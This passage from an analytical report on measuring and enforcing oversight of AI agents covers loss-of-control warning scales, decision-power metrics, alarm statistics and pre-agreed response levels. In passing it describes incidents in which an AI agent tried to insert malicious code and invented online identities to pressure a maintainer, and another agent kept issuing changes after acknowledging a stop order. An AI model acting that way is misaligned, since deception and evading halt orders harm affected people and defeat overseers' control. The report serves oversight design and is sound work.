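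The most promising public source for φ itself may be the Loss of Control Observatory's count of incidents on X, which goes back to 12 October 2025. If the count continued without a gap, it contained a little over 400 daily observations by the end of November 2026, barely enough to detect a steady rise in φ from 0.5 to 0.9. Publicity could also raise φ, because one widely shared story may lead to several days of extra posts.

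## Combining the indicators and deciding when to act

A regulator with figures for traceability, sanctions, audits and recovery times still has to decide whether to order more checks, suspend some agents or do nothing. Two frameworks published in 2026 are meant to combine scattered evidence about AI into an overall judgement. One grades how AI systems behave, and the other tracks how much power people have over decisions. Both are useful, but neither measures most of the enforcement chain.

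### Warning levels for agents' behaviour

The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, adapted a method that intelligence agencies used in the Cold War to anticipate missile launches and troop movements. Analysts list worrying behaviours in advance, which they call indicators, and then look for documented cases, which they call indications. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, propose seven indicators:

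| Indicator | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Scheming | Covertly pursuing misaligned goals while appearing aligned |
| Manipulation | Exploiting vulnerable users or weak oversight |
| Deception | Systematically creating false beliefs |
| Self-preservation | Avoiding shutdown, correction or replacement |
| Unauthorised resource acquisition | Obtaining access, tools or other resources beyond what the operator allowed |
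| Goal misgeneralisation | Competently pursuing the wrong goal in situations that training did not cover |
| Model and behaviour drift | Gradually becoming less aligned after release |

They combine these into a scale, modelled partly on Britain's terrorism threat levels. In shortened form, it runs as follows:

| Level | Main conditions |
|---|---|
| 0 | No indications anywhere |
| 1 | Indications only in research or controlled tests |
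| 2 | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings that point to the same indicator |
| 3 | A consistent pattern across real incidents, or two or more indicators in the same system |
| 4 | Widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, strategic concealment, measurable harm |
| 5 | Control mechanisms have failed, corrections do not work, and harm is occurring at scale |

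In August, the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) placed that summer's incidents at level 2. These incidents included the attack on Hugging Face, three of the break-ins by Anthropic's models, and a cybersecurity test by the UK's AI Security Institute. In that test, an agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and invented online identities to pressure the project's maintainer, who refused the code. The paper matched this case to the indicators for unauthorised resource acquisition, deception and manipulation.

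Level 2 seems low for that case, because two indicators in the same system are enough for level 3. Level 4 includes three indicators in one case, but it's unclear whether a case must also meet that level's other conditions, such as measurable harm. IST had reasons for caution, since the testers had allowed internet access and switched off some safeguards, and they found no resulting harm. Still, another analyst could apply the same scale and reach a different level. Anyone building such a scale should say whether a level requires all of its conditions or any one of them, and have two people rate the same cases separately to see how often they agree.

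The scale also leaves out most of what enforcers do. Suppose two countries each have ten incidents of the same kind, and one traces and penalises all ten while the other does nothing. Both could be at level 2, because the effectiveness of corrections is a condition only at level 5. A country that looks harder for incidents may even get a worse rating. Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, argues that the ability to detect loss of control has not kept pace with what AI can do. If so, a low level could reflect poor detection.

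### Who can settle a decision

*A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026) uses social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups make decisions. A coalition is decisive if its members can settle the outcome whatever everyone else wants. A decisive coalition is minimal if losing any one member would end that power. The model has three metrics: the distribution of decisive coalitions, the size of the minimal ones, and their composition (how many members are people and how many are AI systems).

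Suppose that a marketplace panel of five votes on whether to suspend a principal's account. A majority decides, so any three members form a minimal coalition, and there are ten ways to choose three members from five. The marketplace then gradually replaces people with AI reviewers:

| Panel | Minimal coalitions | Size | All human | Mixed | All AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 people | 10 | 3 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
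| 3 people, 2 AI reviewers | 10 | 3 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 2 people, 3 AI reviewers | 10 | 3 | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| 1 AI reviewer | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A panel's composition gives an earlier warning than its size, which does not change until the last row. The three people on the second panel can still settle a case without the AI reviewers if they all agree. On the third panel, only the AI reviewers can settle a case on their own.

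The second panel may be worse off than the table suggests. If its two AI reviewers run on the same model and always vote alike, they need only one person's support to win a vote, while a person who disagrees with them has to persuade both of the other people.

The last row is an example of the end state that Moon and Boudreaux identify, in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. That coalition could have several members, but when it has only one, social choice theorists call that member a dictator, as in *Impossibility in Belief Merging* (2016).

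For high-stakes areas, Moon and Boudreaux recommend considering a minimum number of people in decisive coalitions. The marketplace could require at least one person in every coalition that can suspend an account. The second panel would meet this rule and the third would not.

The model covers only one step of the enforcement chain, the decision to impose a consequence. A panel of five people would get a perfect score even if the marketplace detected only 1% of violations or never carried out a suspension. The metrics also count a person who approves every AI recommendation as a full human member, so evaluators need to read them alongside override rates. RAND, where both researchers work, is developing "agency audits" to assess how new AI models affect human decision-making.

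### Reporting the weakest step

The steps of enforcement multiply, so averaging them can be badly misleading. Both of these marketplaces have an average of 61%:

| | First marketplace | Second marketplace |
|---|---|---|
| Violations detected | 61% | 90% |
| Detected cases attributed | 61% | 90% |
| Attributed cases with an effective consequence | 61% | 3% |
| Average of the three | 61% | 61% |
| Sanctioned-violation rate | 23% | 2.4% |

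The second marketplace is better at two of the three steps, but it sanctions only about a tenth as many of its violations. If the 3% fell to zero, the average would still be 60%.

The sanctioned-violation rate avoids this problem but does not show at which step cases are lost. A report should therefore put the weakest step beside the total, for example "2.4%, weakest step: consequences, 3%". Adding five percentage points to that step would raise the total to 6.5%, while adding five to detection would raise it only to 2.6%. The weakest step is the first place to look for improvements, though another step may be a better choice if it is much cheaper to improve.

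Audit coverage and unmonitored computing power do not belong in the multiplication. Audit coverage already affects the detection rate, so including both would count the same weakness twice. Unmonitored computing power limits how widely the result applies. If enforcers sanction 12% of violations by agents on monitored clusters, but a third of all violations come from agents elsewhere and go unpunished, the overall sanction rate is 8%.

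### Two marketplaces over six quarters

The next two tables show invented data for two other marketplaces over a year and a half. Traceability is the share of actions with a recorded delegation, and audit coverage is the share of orders that software scans. The software catches 60% of planted violations at both marketplaces throughout. Recovery time is how long reviewers take to clear 1,000 planted flags on top of their ordinary work. Clustering is the variance of weekly violations divided by their average, which is about 1 when violations are independent.

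**First marketplace**

| Quarter | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traceability | 62% | 60% | 57% | 55% | 52% | 50% |
| Sanctioned-violation rate | 12.0% | 11.4% | 10.7% | 10.1% | 9.5% | 9.0% |
| Audit coverage | 90% | 88% | 85% | 83% | 80% | 78% |
| Recovery time (days) | 5 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| Clustering | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.2 |

**Second marketplace**

| Quarter | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
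|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traceability | 60% | 61% | 60% | 59% | 60% | 61% |
| Sanctioned-violation rate | 12.0% | 11.8% | 12.1% | 12.0% | 11.9% | 12.1% |
| Audit coverage | 90% | 90% | 91% | 90% | 90% | 91% |
| Recovery time (days) | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 12 | 21 |
| Clustering | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.4 | 1.7 | 2.6 | 4.1 |

An index that averaged the three percentages would score the first marketplace 46 and the second 55 in the last quarter, even though the second has the more urgent problem.

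Enforcement in the first marketplace appears to be eroding gradually. If each tracing drill used 200 actions, a fall of two or three points from one quarter to the next could easily be chance. The 12-point fall over the whole period probably isn't, because the margin of error for that difference is about 10 points. If the sanctioned-violation rate keeps falling at the same pace, it will drop from 9% to 6% in about 15 months, which leaves time to find the cause.

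The decline may have occurred only because agents now place more orders through outside platforms, which were always harder to trace. Auditors could check by repeating the first quarter's drill with the same mix of orders. If they can still trace about 62%, the change in mix explains the decline, and the marketplace should concentrate on those platforms. If they can trace only 50%, the marketplace has become worse at tracing orders.

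At the second marketplace, the usual measures are steady because reviewers still read every flag. In the first quarter, reviewers cleared 1,000 extra flags in five days, so they had room for 1,400 more a week. They now take 21 days, so they have room for only about 330 more a week. If they can read 2,500 flags a week in total, ordinary flags must have risen from about 1,100 a week to 2,170. At that pace, flags will reach the reviewers' limit in about a quarter and a half.

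The clustering makes this worse, because a large burst of violations could use up the remaining capacity sooner. With 13 weekly counts in a quarter, a ratio above 2 would be unlikely if violations were independent, so the last two figures are probably not due to chance.

Two tests would help identify what is wrong. The marketplace could bring in temporary reviewers and repeat the drill with the same 1,000 flags. If recovery time returned to about five days, a shortage of staff would be the main cause, and hiring would fix it. To investigate the clustering, testers could give 200 copies of the most widely used model the same temptation to overspend. If half of the copies overspent, the testers would have found a shared flaw that extra reviewers could not correct.

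### How often an alarm would be right

Most alarms about rare events are false, as with the forecasts of political instability. Suppose that enforcement has a 2% chance of breaking down in any year, and that a signal catches 80% of breaks but also fires in 10% of the years without one. Over 1,000 years of observations, for example from 100 marketplaces over ten years, the results would be:

| | Break | No break | Total |
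|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 16 | 98 | 114 |
| No alarm | 4 | 882 | 886 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Only 16 of the 114 alarms (about 14%) are right. An alarm is still useful, because it raises the chance of a break from 2% to 14%. Without an alarm, the chance falls to about 0.5%.

When an alarm means a 14% chance of a break, the right response depends on what it costs. If a break would cause $10 million of damage, a measure certain to prevent it would be worth up to $1.4 million. A $20,000 drill is clearly worthwhile, but suspending every agent for a month at a cost of $5 million is not, unless a break would do far more damage or be impossible to reverse.

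A low-effort check can also justify a stronger response later. If a second test is as accurate as the first signal and its errors are independent, a break is coming in about 57% of the cases where both give an alarm. However, both give an alarm before only 64% of breaks. The second test should also measure something different. Recovery time and the number of unread flags would both get worse if half the reviewers were ill, so agreement between them adds little evidence.

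False alarms become more likely as enforcers watch more signals or check them more often. If five independent signals each give a false alarm in 10% of years, at least one will do so in 41% of years. A single signal checked every quarter, with a 10% chance of a false alarm each time, has a 34% chance of giving at least one in a year. Enforcers should therefore decide in advance how many false alarms they can investigate, and set their thresholds accordingly.

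This arithmetic applies to statistical signals, not to direct evidence of a fault, such as a halt order that fails in a drill.

### Who should collect and publish the data

Operators, marketplaces and model vendors each hold only part of the data. All of them could supply records, but an independent auditor should choose the samples and plant the test cases. A public body should define the measures and publish the results on fixed dates, so that a company cannot withhold the results of a bad quarter.

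American companies already have a voluntary channel for some of this information. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), from the US standards institute NIST and the security agencies NSA and CISA, covers "control incidents", in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's limits or human oversight. The agencies also ask companies to report near-misses, which National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* describes as events with a foreseeable or imminent risk of becoming incidents.

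A count of control incidents would miss some violations. The agencies treat overspending by an agent as instructed if a malicious web page tricked the agent into it or the operator ordered it. Both cases can still break a marketplace's rule and need a sanction or a correction, so a reporting form should include them under separate headings.

Reports also need a common format. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* proposes recording the agent's assignment, the boundary it crossed, the evidence, how people contained it and the effects. Reports should also state how many opportunities the agent had to cross a boundary, as the British testers did when they reported unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs.

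When reporting is voluntary, the companies with the worst figures have the most reason to stay silent. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) argues that AI labs should be required to track and publish indicators of how much AI is speeding up AI development. A similar requirement could cover halt drills, planted violations and time to detection.

### When a measure becomes a target

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good one when people make it a target. Suppose the second marketplace promises its managers a bonus if reviewers clear 1,000 planted flags within five days. Reviewers could meet the target by dismissing flags unread. If 50 of the flags described clear violations, the result might be:

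| | Before the bonus | After the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Time to clear 1,000 flags | 21 days | 4 days |
| Clear violations that reviewers recognised | 45 of 50 | 15 of 50 |

The recovery time looks excellent, but reviewers now miss 70% of the violations in front of them. Every indicator has some cheap way to improve it, so each needs a second measure that the same trick would make worse or leave unchanged:

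| Measure | Cheap way to improve it | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Traceability | Attach a name to every action, whether or not it is correct | Seeded actions whose principals the auditors know |
| Sanctioned-violation rate | Stop looking for violations, which lowers the estimated total | A random audit by someone else |
| Audit coverage | Scan everything superficially | Share of planted violations that people recognise |
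| Recovery time | Dismiss flags unread | Clear violations among the planted flags |
| Halt time | Test only simple jobs | Auditors choose the jobs at random |

A measure can also go wrong without any dishonesty, because managers who must improve one number by the end of the quarter will move staff away from work that nobody measures. Auditors can reduce the damage by changing some test cases each time, setting no targets for a few measures, and using results to decide where to investigate before using them to pay bonuses.

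### How often to measure

An annual report on agents would be out of date for most of the year. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the length of task AI can complete is doubling about every 3.6 months. They measure a task's length by how long a skilled person would need, and count it as feasible if a model succeeds half the time. At that pace, feasible tasks become about 1.8 times as long in a quarter and about ten times as long in a year.

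The growth rate of METR's time horizon seems fairly robust for the tasks in its tests. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, which would still mean growth of roughly 8 to 13 times a year. The task lengths were much less certain, and a plausible systematic error could change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

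Progress at real work may be slower. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that company data show much slower growth than extrapolations of these tests. OpenAI estimated that its agents completed 23% of research tasks lasting two to four hours in March 2026, and 35% of tasks lasting four to eight hours by October. The length of task they could complete at a given success rate had therefore more than doubled in seven months. Even doubling every seven months would more than triple that length in a year, which is too fast for annual measurement.

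The amount of work agents do can grow even faster. The median OpenAI researcher's daily use of coding agents, valued at list prices, rose by 62% between September and October. Reviewers could therefore go from having plenty of spare capacity to having none within a month.

A reasonable schedule would match each measure to its cost and to how quickly it can change:

| When | What to measure |
|---|---|
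| Every week | Unread flags, spare reviewer capacity, violations by model |
| Every month | Halt drills and recovery drills |
| Every quarter | Tracing drills, planted violations, random audits |
| When a widely used agent gets a new model | Repeat the standard test cases before most users switch |

The results also have to be published quickly. If the second marketplace's sixth-quarter results came out three months late, by the time anyone read them its reviewers would be almost at their limit.

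### Actions to agree in advance

People who wait for a crisis to decide how to respond will have to argue about costs, authority and evidence at the same time. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* found no clear thresholds for when such an incident should trigger an emergency response. The IST scale describes conditions for each level but assigns no actions to them.

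A marketplace could agree on something like this with its largest customers and its regulator:

| Level | Condition | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | All measures are within their usual range | Continue the regular schedule |
| Check | One signal is outside its range | Repeat the test within a week and look for innocent explanations |
| Strengthen | A second, independent test confirms the problem, or the weakest step falls below an agreed minimum | Add reviewers, lower agents' spending limits and test twice as often |
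| Restrict | Tests or incidents show that a step has failed for one kind of agent | Suspend high-stakes actions by those agents and tell their principals |
| Stop | Agents continue after a halt order, or nobody can tell what they are doing | Revoke their credentials, block their accounts and notify the authorities |

The first marketplace would be at "strengthen" if the repeated drill confirmed that tracing had worsened. The second would start at "check" and could move up within days, because its drill with temporary reviewers would be quick.

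The stopping condition does not require anyone to show that an agent meant to resist. Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI* proposes a similar standard for military systems, under which control of an operation has failed if the people responsible cannot prevent, interrupt or contain unauthorised actions in time. In the op-ed's example, a system acknowledges an order to stop redirecting shipments while a delegated agent keeps issuing changes through another service. Records outside the system's control are therefore the best evidence that a halt worked.

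Each level also needs a condition for returning to normal. Without one, restrictions will either last too long or end when someone complains. The American agencies recommend checking that monitors, logs, network restrictions and shutdown mechanisms work before restarting agents, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. Senior leaders should also be satisfied with the remaining risk.

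### Automatic triggers

The actions could begin automatically when a measure crosses its threshold, or a person could decide each time. Automatic actions would be faster, though people are sometimes fast enough. In the British test, staff ended the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of detecting unusual data transfers. But OpenAI's on-call staff saw suspicious scanning in June and advised that there was no need to stop the run that caused it. An automatic rule would also be harder to set aside when stopping is expensive.

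A threshold still depends on a measurement that people can dispute. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that Anthropic set a threshold at the point where AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. By then, it plans to have made its AI harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its AI development. In August, Anthropic said it did not believe its models had reached the threshold. METR later estimated that Anthropic's AI was improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR's Ajeya Cotra said the threshold seemed to have been crossed already, as Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

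METR's best guess was that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up. If that means 80% of the extra progress, AI alone accounts for a pace of about 1.8, just below the threshold, while all causes together reach it. METR's range runs from well below the threshold to well above it. An automatic rule should therefore state which causes count, who makes the estimate, and whether the central figure or one end of the range triggers action.

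The case against automatic triggers is strongest for drastic measures. With the signal in the earlier example, 86% of automatic shutdowns would be mistakes. If agents were ordering medicine for hospitals, a mistaken shutdown could do more harm than the violations. An attacker who learned the threshold could also cause a shutdown, for example by flooding reviewers with false complaints. And companies that expect a costly automatic response have more reason to manipulate the measure or demand a threshold so high that nothing reaches it.

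It makes sense to automate responses that cause little disruption and are easy to reverse, such as repeating a test, calling in extra reviewers or holding large orders for an hour. Moderately disruptive restrictions could take effect after 48 hours unless a named person cancels them and publishes the reason. People could then stop a mistaken restriction, but agents would not stay unrestricted just because nobody acted. A person should normally decide on a general shutdown. The main exception is when monitoring fails, because automatically pausing high-stakes actions is then safer than letting agents continue unmonitored.

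Before adopting these triggers, the marketplace should apply them to its past records and count how often each would have fired. A trigger is probably too sensitive if it would have restricted agents in five of the last six quarters, and it needs a lower threshold or a different measure if it would not have fired during a known failure.
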